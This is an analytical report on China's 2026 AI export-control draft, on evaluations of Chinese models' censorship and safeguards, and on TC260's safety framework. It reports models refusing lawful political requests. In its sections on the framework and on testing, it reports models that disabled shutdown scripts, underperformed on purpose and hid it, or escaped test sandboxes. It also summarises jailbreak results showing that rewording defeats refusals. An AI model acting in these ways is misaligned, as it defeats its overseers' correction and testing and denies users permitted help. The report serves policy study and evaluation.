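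A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of current Chinese models adds little danger, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. American and British government testers likewise rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as lagging significantly.

The engineer's argument is reasonable for threats to China from large-scale use. It is weaker for harms that a few users could cause, since a small group can rent enough chips to run one copy of a model. It also depends on Chinese models staying behind, and the existence of a stronger model elsewhere becomes less reassuring as they improve.

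### The meetings of summer 2026

In early July 2026, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and NDRC officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. Neither the ministries nor the companies commented.

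The participants considered limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Two sources thought the limits might apply only to future models.

Officials had been increasing their control over the industry all year. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the government issued broad rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese technology, data or national security. The government was also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export laws.

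An American model seems to have added to the urgency. Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and feared that the US government might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, responded by calling for China to build its own Mythos. The US government was also restricting exports, and in June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to disable the models for everyone for a time.

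At a roundtable in May, held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Basic open-source technology would need only a filing. "Strategic and frontier" technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed. Another legal scholar, Huang Li, would forbid companies from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. No binding Chinese rule on AI models has so far tied a ban to a named catastrophic hazard, as her proposal does. A major state research fund supported her work, but that does not make it government policy.

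The outcome was still undecided in late July. The Financial Times reported on 21 July that the commerce ministry was consulting chip companies as well as AI developers, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised people who build on Chinese open models not to expect them to disappear, but also not to assume that every future model would be open.

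### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry based the revision on the Foreign Trade Law.

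Chinese law classifies technology as prohibited from export, restricted or freely exportable. Companies need a licence to export restricted technology, and officials can refuse to grant one. According to Xinhua, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, and the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

Whether a large model would be prohibited or restricted depends partly on its training data. Whatever its size, a model would be prohibited if its developer had trained it on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and restricted if trained on "important data", the class below. Agents above a certain performance level would be restricted, or prohibited if they mainly serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. These details come from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated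 with the state broadcaster CCTV. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists restricted hardware items, such as design technology for certain advanced AI chips and flash memory.

The ministry defined an export as a transfer of restricted technology from inside China to another country. Its spokesperson explained in published answers that much of what AI companies do abroad would therefore not count.

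| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software | No licence needed |
| Puts a small version on a user's own device | No licence needed |
| Shares technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
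| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model for a foreign customer in another setting | Ordinary licence, unless another exception applies |
| Exports technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Prohibited |

In the table, a company may need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but it would get an automatic licence to release the same model to the whole world. This would make little sense if the ministry were mainly trying to prevent misuse, since the bank is a known customer and a public release would also reach criminals. The spokesperson explained that China wants to support an open-source ecosystem, so on this point the ministry put promotion ahead of control.

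Even an automatic licence would give officials advance notice of a release. The commerce ministry could later replace automatic licences with ordinary ones for the most capable models, which would let it hold back a release in a way the CAC's filing procedure does not allow. The draft sets no danger threshold for switching to ordinary licences.

It is also unclear whether the ban on malicious-code technology covers only systems built for attacks or any model that can write good malware. The narrow reading is more likely, because many strong general models can write some malware and the ministry promised that most AI technology would stay unrestricted. The restriction on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery raises the same problem, because most good programming models can find flaws in code.

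### What the size limits catch

The draft also sets numerical thresholds for the models it covers. Yuyuan Tantian mentions more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capabilities among the top ten in the world, but doesn't explain whether a model must meet all three. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models with over 2 trillion parameters would be restricted, which suggests that size alone may be enough.

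These limits can give very different answers for the same model. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where "active" parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had 1 trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. K2 was therefore at half of the size limit but only 3 percent of the computing limit. A model with twice as many parameters could exceed the first limit while remaining far below the second.

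The 10²⁶ threshold also appears in American rules, including a Biden administration order of 2023 and California's SB 53. Regulators use it as a rough sign that a model might have dangerous capabilities, because nobody can measure these before training. Under the "top ten" criterion, by contrast, a model would drop off the list when better ones appeared, even if it remained just as useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon. The criterion fits a government that wants to protect an advantage. It also has a practical justification, since there is little point in blocking the export of something that foreigners can get elsewhere.

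### Registration, and the draft's status in December

The ministries started collecting information without waiting for the final catalogue. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology. The requirement applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign ownership or control. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list and, if so, reports the buyer or user, the country, the purpose and the expected value.

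By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released models as open source and licensed them for use overseas, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The whole process took less than a week. The announcement describes registration as a way to learn about demand and risks and mentions no test that a model has to pass, so *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, goes too far in calling the process an approval. The two companies may have had to prepare in advance, but the new duty to register did not delay them for long.

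Zhipu was also distributing an open model, GLM-5.3, that month, while the proposed ban on malicious-code technology was out for comment (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

Public comments closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, the AI entries still appear to be a draft, though the duty to register is already in force and lasts until a final version replaces it. In an earlier revision, the commerce ministry proposed controls on battery technology on 2 January 2025 and adopted them after public consultation, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They were in the catalogue by July. If the AI controls move at the same speed, they would take effect in about April or May 2027.

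The final text may be milder still. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI entries as the industry changed and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Consistent with this, officials discussed limits on the most advanced models of every kind in the summer, but by October the proposed rules exempted online access and gave open releases automatic licences. Developers had won similar concessions when the CAC softened its chatbot rules in 2023.

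### Four reasons for the controls

The proposed controls may be meant to protect China's technical lead. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times spoke of preventing the outflow of core technologies, and one of them, the economist Cui Fan, wants to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best work. The rest of the export-control catalogue supports this explanation. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets the battery entries as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in batteries, and the new draft adds solar technology in which Chinese companies are also ahead. The commerce ministry promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

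The rules on core data and on agents for defence are clearly meant to protect national security by keeping foreigners from extracting Chinese secrets or studying the systems that run Chinese infrastructure. A government could want this protection even if AI posed no danger to anyone else.

**Misuse.** The spokesperson warned that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that it could harm both China and the common security of humanity if a "non-state actor or malicious entity" got it. This is a real concern, and the proposed ban would bind companies. But the spokesperson gave no example of an AI entry covering help with biological or chemical weapons. The draft does prohibit the export of some technology for handling pathogens, which it lists under biomedicine.

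The spokesperson said the controls should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and called for countries to deal together with the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. "Getting out of control" (*shikong*) may not mean that AI escapes human control, because the spokesperson had earlier applied the same word to AI, biomedicine and solar technology together. Solar panels can't act on their own, so there the word must mean that technology gets out of the state's hands or is put to uses the state can't manage. The remark about human control is much clearer, but it only states a purpose, and the ministry's explanation sets no matching test or limit.

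Export controls are a poor defence against losing control of an AI system, because a company could train an extremely dangerous model and run it in Shanghai without exporting anything. The October draft would restrict what Chinese companies send abroad but leave them as free as before to develop frontier models at home. Yuyuan Tantian describes this distinction approvingly, explaining that the government is managing the act of exporting rather than the technology itself.

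### Whether Beijing will close its models

Observers have predicted a crackdown on open weights since R1 appeared, and the meetings and the export draft are the best evidence for it. The Chinese government has ordered Meta to give up Manus and discussed treating leaks as national security offences. It evidently regards AI as a strategic asset, and governments do not usually let anyone download strategic assets for free. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, describes the draft as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to competing with Washington.

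Cheung and Wang interpret the policy as a calculated strategy. In August they expected Beijing to move towards "tiered governance", with basic models unrestricted, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept in China. The October draft does have tiers, as they expected, but its middle tier requires only an automatic licence, which is much weaker than a security review. Under the draft, whether a model must stay in China would depend mainly on its data and customers, whereas Chen Bing and Huang Li had proposed looking at the technology and its capabilities.

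Webster doubts that Beijing has settled on a strategy. He sees an unresolved tension between the calls for openness and for stronger awareness of risk in Xi's July speech. His account fits the events of the autumn better, because the commerce ministry created a way to control open releases and then arranged for almost nothing to be held back. This could be the start of a stricter system, or a compromise that remains acceptable to all sides until an accident occurs.

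Yuyuan Tantian argues that openness is good for safety because testing a model costs far less than training one, and open weights let researchers and governments everywhere look for faults that a closed company might miss or hide. This is a serious argument for models with today's abilities, and many Western researchers agree with it. It is less persuasive for faults discovered after release, since the people most likely to exploit them can keep the copy they already have. TC260's safety framework, also from the government's side, includes warnings about open-source models.

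Webster thinks a cyber threat to China is much more likely to change Beijing's mind than a political one. Officials are already afraid of Mythos, and anyone could use a Chinese model with similar capabilities if its developer published the weights. An attack on a Chinese hospital or power grid with a Chinese open model would probably lead to stricter licences, just as the Xiaomi crash quickly led to new rules for driver assistance. Carmakers could apply those rules through a software update, but a developer could not update copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

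## How Chinese models handle political questions and dangerous requests

Chinese AI models refuse many requests that concern Chinese politics. Recent models also refuse most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but testers have got around the safeguards of several leading models, and in some tests the models never refused. These results don't clearly show whether developers care more about politics than about danger, because researchers have mostly tested political and dangerous requests separately, with different questions and scores. The one study that compared the two directly found no clear difference.

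### Political questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events censored on Chinese social media, and asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

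The models also gave false answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer can do more harm than a refusal because a user who doesn't know the name has no reason to doubt it.

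The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models did not do worse simply because they were less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. That is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain the result. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so only the DeepSeek figures are a useful guide to recent models.

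Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government.

| Setting of the request | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
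|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was in China, it referred the user to official channels. The activity was the same in both cases, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise, even in support of the government. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in its favour, but only 24 percent of requests that just expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors also focus more on stopping people from organising than on silencing criticism. But the models still refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, even though three of the four could tell criticism from organising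 about 95 percent of the time when asked to classify the requests. Developers may make the models overly cautious because they risk more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a permitted one.

Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a much broader range of subjects and found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5 percent of English prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent. DeepSeek often refused prompts on topics such as freedom of speech in China, but someone who uses it for programming or homework may never notice the censorship.

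The models' responses also depend on the language of the request. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and other places shrank considerably, partly because the models often avoided the request without openly refusing it. They did this in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so a test that counts only refusals will miss much of the censorship that Chinese users face.

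Some of the slant probably comes from the training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature found that Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence what models write about China. This affects developers everywhere, including those Chinese officials have never inspected. It may explain some of the American models' refusals in the table, but it is unlikely to explain a refusal rate of 86 percent.

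### Filters and trained behaviour

People who download a model's weights get its trained refusals but not the filters on the developer's service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, run through DeepSeek's own API in early 2025. In some cases the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which is a sign of a filter. Someone running R1 on their own computer would not get that message.

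Other restrictions seem to be in the weights, since Perplexity would not have needed to retrain R1 if DeepSeek had relied on filters alone. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of the weights from those of the filters in their experiment, so it is unclear how much of the 86 percent would remain in a downloaded model.

### Hacking, weapons and manipulation

Evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities separately from its safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Most of the published figures on Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

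Chinese models are behind the best American ones at hacking but are catching up. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. The main exercise is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack, though perhaps not much harder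 if it were small and badly protected.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these offensive tasks. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the tests don't show that those models would have refused.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But it never refused any of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The biology result is therefore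 evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not establish that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found a much larger difference between direct and manipulated requests in a newer model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), they report that the model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4 percent of manipulated ones. Moonshot had evidently trained the model to refuse to help with such attacks, but the training gave little protection against someone who knew how to get around it.

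Chinese institutions have found similar weaknesses. In November 2025 the state institute CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to a summary in Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced manipulation.

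CAICT, which helps write China's AI standards, did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in its report. It observed that Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. Other Chinese researchers do work on frontier risks. A team from the Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test. None of the seven models the team tested in 2025 got past real cyber defences.

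In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment based on UK AISI's software, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reported that UK AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users have to configure the software themselves. Moonshot did not immediately comment. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters survey of official Chinese statements, mentions the episode but no official reply to it. The test set-up may have been at fault, which gave officials in Beijing an easy reason to ignore the episode.

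### The same models in both kinds of test

CAISI has tested two 2025 models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, for political slant and hacking ability. Its political score is the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. The table combines results from CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation and its later Kimi evaluation.

| Measure | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
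|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Party talking points, in Chinese | About 26% | About 26% |
| Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% | No figure |
| Hacking tasks solved, CVE-Bench | 36.0% | 50.5% |
| Hacking tasks solved, Cybench | 35.5% | 40.0% |

Kimi's political score fell to 7 percent in English. The American models answered 8 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. GPT-5 solved 65.6 percent of the tasks in CVE-Bench and 73.5 percent of those in Cybench.

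The table shows that a developer can release a model that follows the Party line in Chinese and gives in easily to malicious users. It does not establish that DeepSeek is better at protecting the Party's reputation than at refusing criminals. The 94 percent comes from requests that used a jailbreak, while the political score comes from ordinary questions. A political score of 26 percent also means that the model did not agree with most of the talking points. The hacking scores measure ability, and a highly capable model could still refuse every malicious request.

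A fair comparison would put political and other harmful requests to the same models under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues came closest, with 58 requests of each kind, matched for severity. The political requests covered topics such as rigging elections and staging coups, and the others came from a standard set of harmful instructions. Relative to the American models, the Chinese models' refusal rate was 18.4 percentage points higher for the political requests than for the others. But randomly relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The study is therefore strong evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case, but only weak evidence that they treat politics more strictly than other dangers.

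### Why the safeguards differ

The evaluators found that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro usually refuse dangerous requests that are stated bluntly but often comply with disguised ones. The filing test explains much of this pattern. It requires models to refuse a certain share of requests for banned content, which probably includes openly violent requests, but it doesn't check whether users can trick the model. A developer who prepared only for this test would end up with a model that behaves in roughly this way.

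Chinese models' political training does not seem much more resistant to manipulation than their training on other dangers. In a separate experiment with requests about authoritarian politics, Liu and colleagues reworded the English requests that Chinese models had first refused and got answers to 74.5 percent of them. Rewording worked much less often on Claude and Gemini. These preliminary results suggest that Chinese developers have a general problem making their models resist manipulation, and have not simply neglected non-political dangers.

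A lack of money and experience may be part of that problem. Repeatedly attacking one's own model and fixing the faults takes skilled people and computing power, and Chinese labs are short of chips. But training a model to refuse direct requests is much cheaper, and Moonshot's 0.3 percent shows that a Chinese start-up can do it well. Limited resources are therefore a better excuse for weak resistance to jailbreaks than for a model that never refuses.

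Some Chinese executives offer another explanation, that their models are not yet strong enough to be dangerous. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). This explanation was easier to believe when Chinese models were further behind American ones. If they are four to seven months behind on hacking, Chinese developers will face the risks that worry American developers now within the year.

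The American evaluators also have an interest in the outcome. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The set-up of the safeguard tests also favours American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the American companies' extra filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. This realistically reflects what people get when they download the models, but CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have done better. Part of the gap is therefore due to the difference between closed and open models, whatever country they come from.

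Bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. CAICT had a strong incentive to make Chinese models look good and still found them easy to misuse. CAISI also reported a result favorable to a Chinese model. Publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, whereas agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528 had been 12 times more likely than American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. The tests differed, but this looks like real progress in less than a year.

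### What developers publish about risk

Among the leading open-weight developers, Moonshot has recently disclosed the most about a dangerous capability. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

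Here a Chinese developer held back a capability because of the harm it might do. For open-weight models, this works better than training the model to refuse, because users can easily remove refusals but would have to teach the model the missing skills themselves. However, the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor.

The announcement came eight days after the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI for writing malicious code. Moonshot must have started earlier, because a company has to filter data before training a model on it. It may still have been responding to the government's meetings with AI companies that summer, or to the criticism of K3. No public rule required it to weaken the model.

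Other developers have disclosed less. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's programming scores but reported no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or the security of agents, as CAISI noted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke. The warning does not commit DeepSeek to any action.

A full catastrophic-risk policy would state in advance which test results would make a company delay or cancel a release. Moonshot has taken a step toward this by saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that limit rises as competitors' models improve, so if an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous one too without exceeding it.

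## Official documents on catastrophic risk: the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official account of how AI might cause a catastrophe. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version treated loss of control as something that might happen one day, while the third described models that had reportedly refused to shut down. Companies don't have to follow the framework. Regulators have turned its passage on labelling AI content into binding rules, but not its passages on weapons or loss of control.

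### From 1.0 to 2.0

| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI might one day copy itself and try to seize control | This might follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown or hidden their abilities |
| Open-weight models | No separate warning, but flaws in any base model can spread | Criminals could train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't repair every copy |
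| Grading of risks | A proposal to grade AI systems | Three factors: intelligence, type of use and scale | The same factors, with an appendix on grading |

In version 1.0, TC260 covered loss of control in one sentence at the end of its list of risks. The sentence says that future AI might gather resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 1.0 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing views on work and having children. It proposed two technical measures for ethical risks. Developers were to check data and outputs for discrimination, and AI systems in fields such as government and infrastructure were to have emergency controls. Emergency controls might help with loss of control, but neither measure would detect a model that had begun to copy itself.

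In 2025 the drafters added the leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times. Version 2.0 also offers more remedies, including the emergency stops, such as circuit breakers, and a new appendix under which humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, the legal scholar on TC260, wrote that this version had brought existential risks "into policy considerations", as Sheehan and Singer report.

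Version 1.0 of the framework already stated that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It called on developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training and to trace what customers use AI systems for. Version 2.0 keeps the advice on training data and explains the source of the danger in more detail. Sheehan and Singer call this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably gives models some knowledge with military uses. Moonshot took a similar approach when it removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

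Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. Its only proposed remedy was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment would do nothing about a criminal who deliberately retrains a sound model.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the different stages of an AI system's life. Version 2.0 is certainly more practical, but the contrast is slightly overdrawn. The article lists a way to roll a model back to an earlier version as a new measure, although 1.0 had already recommended this for commercial products.

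### Version 3.0: models that resist shutdown

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves. It asks whether the technology could develop faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for vigilance.

The most striking passage is a box on unintended autonomous behaviour, which the drafters base on industry reports:

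- Some models received an order to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on with their task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, did worse on purpose and covered up what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The framework doesn't name the models. One likely source for the last example is a July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face analysed with the help of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to The Straits Times. The framework points out that such behaviour also calls safety testing into question, since a model that hides its abilities could pass.

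Version 3.0 also treats some warning signs of loss of control as technical faults. Version 1.0 described loss of control only as an ethical worry about the future. Version 3.0 still lists escape from human control among AI's wider effects on society, but it classes deceiving evaluators and refusing instructions as inherent flaws of models, along with false answers and weak resistance to attack. This description is more useful because engineers can test for a flaw and try to fix it. It is also harder to dismiss as science fiction.

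The AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that no developer can update every copy. It is just as critical of closed models, whose safety rules outsiders can't easily inspect. This balance suits the Chinese government, which wants its companies to keep publishing weights.

Version 3.0 of the framework calls innovation the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, promises to study shared criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Version 1.0 had already put innovation first, and the promise does not specify who would set the criteria or what companies would have to do. Version 3.0 also makes a smaller change that may matter more, adding threats to "human survival and development" to a principle that, in 1.0, promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

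The countermeasures in version 3.0 of the framework depend on how serious a risk is. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, describes a combination of tests by the company, checks by outside bodies and spot checks by regulators. Under the framework, companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and be able to find the cause of a fault and deal with it. Regulators should give companies room to make mistakes in "sandboxes", or supervised trials of new technology.

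The AI Safety Governance Framework grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A very capable model that only its developers can use would score high on intelligence but low on spread, so its overall grade would depend on how regulators combine the three criteria. The number of people reached is a sensible measure of harm for a political rumour, but a poor one for a model that might escape from a laboratory.

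Officials admit that the tests aren't ready. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre that helped draft 3.0, told state television that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Foreign testers found recent Chinese models weakest on guardrails.

### Who writes the framework

TC260 publishes the framework under the CAC's guidance, with contributions from many organisations. The national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, organised the work on version 2.0, whose acknowledgements list research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) also describes the government drafting the framework with research organisations and leading companies. For version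 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework is good evidence of what China's official experts think about AI, but weaker evidence of what the country's leaders are prepared to do. The companies involved know how their models work, but they have little reason to support advice that would be expensive if it became a binding rule.

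The framework is not legally binding. It is a technical document from a standards committee, ranks below even a recommended national standard, and carries no penalties. It can still influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may follow it when they supervise AI products. In the fuller Chinese version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he calls it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. He also expects companies that follow it to win more trust from their customers.

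Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

### How a passage becomes binding

Labelling is the best example of that speed, because it went all the way from voluntary advice to enforcement:

1. In September 2024, the drafters of version 1.0 called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels for AI output.
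2. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need to carry out the framework.
3. In March 2025, the CAC and three other bodies issued the labelling measures, and a mandatory national standard set the format.
4. On 1 September 2025, the measures took effect.
5. In April 2026, the CAC took action against three ByteDance services over missing labels.

It took less than a year for the advice to become legally binding and about 19 months for it to be enforced against one of China's largest technology companies. The framework may not be the only reason, though. The Interim Measures had required labels on AI images and video since 2023, so the framework was probably describing something the CAC already intended to do.

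Version 1.0 also proposed that developers register any AI system whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a certain threshold, and protect it throughout its life, including during research and testing. This would have mattered far more for catastrophic risk, because it would have covered a powerful model before the public could use it. Two years later, the CAC's filing procedure still depends on whether a service is open to the public. The commerce ministry did propose thresholds for computing power and model size in October 2026, but only for exports.

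No passage on weapons or loss of control has become binding on model developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* noted in early 2025 that TC260's plans for its standards included frontier risks. But the finished standard for testing chatbots omits the sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons that had appeared in the 2024 version.

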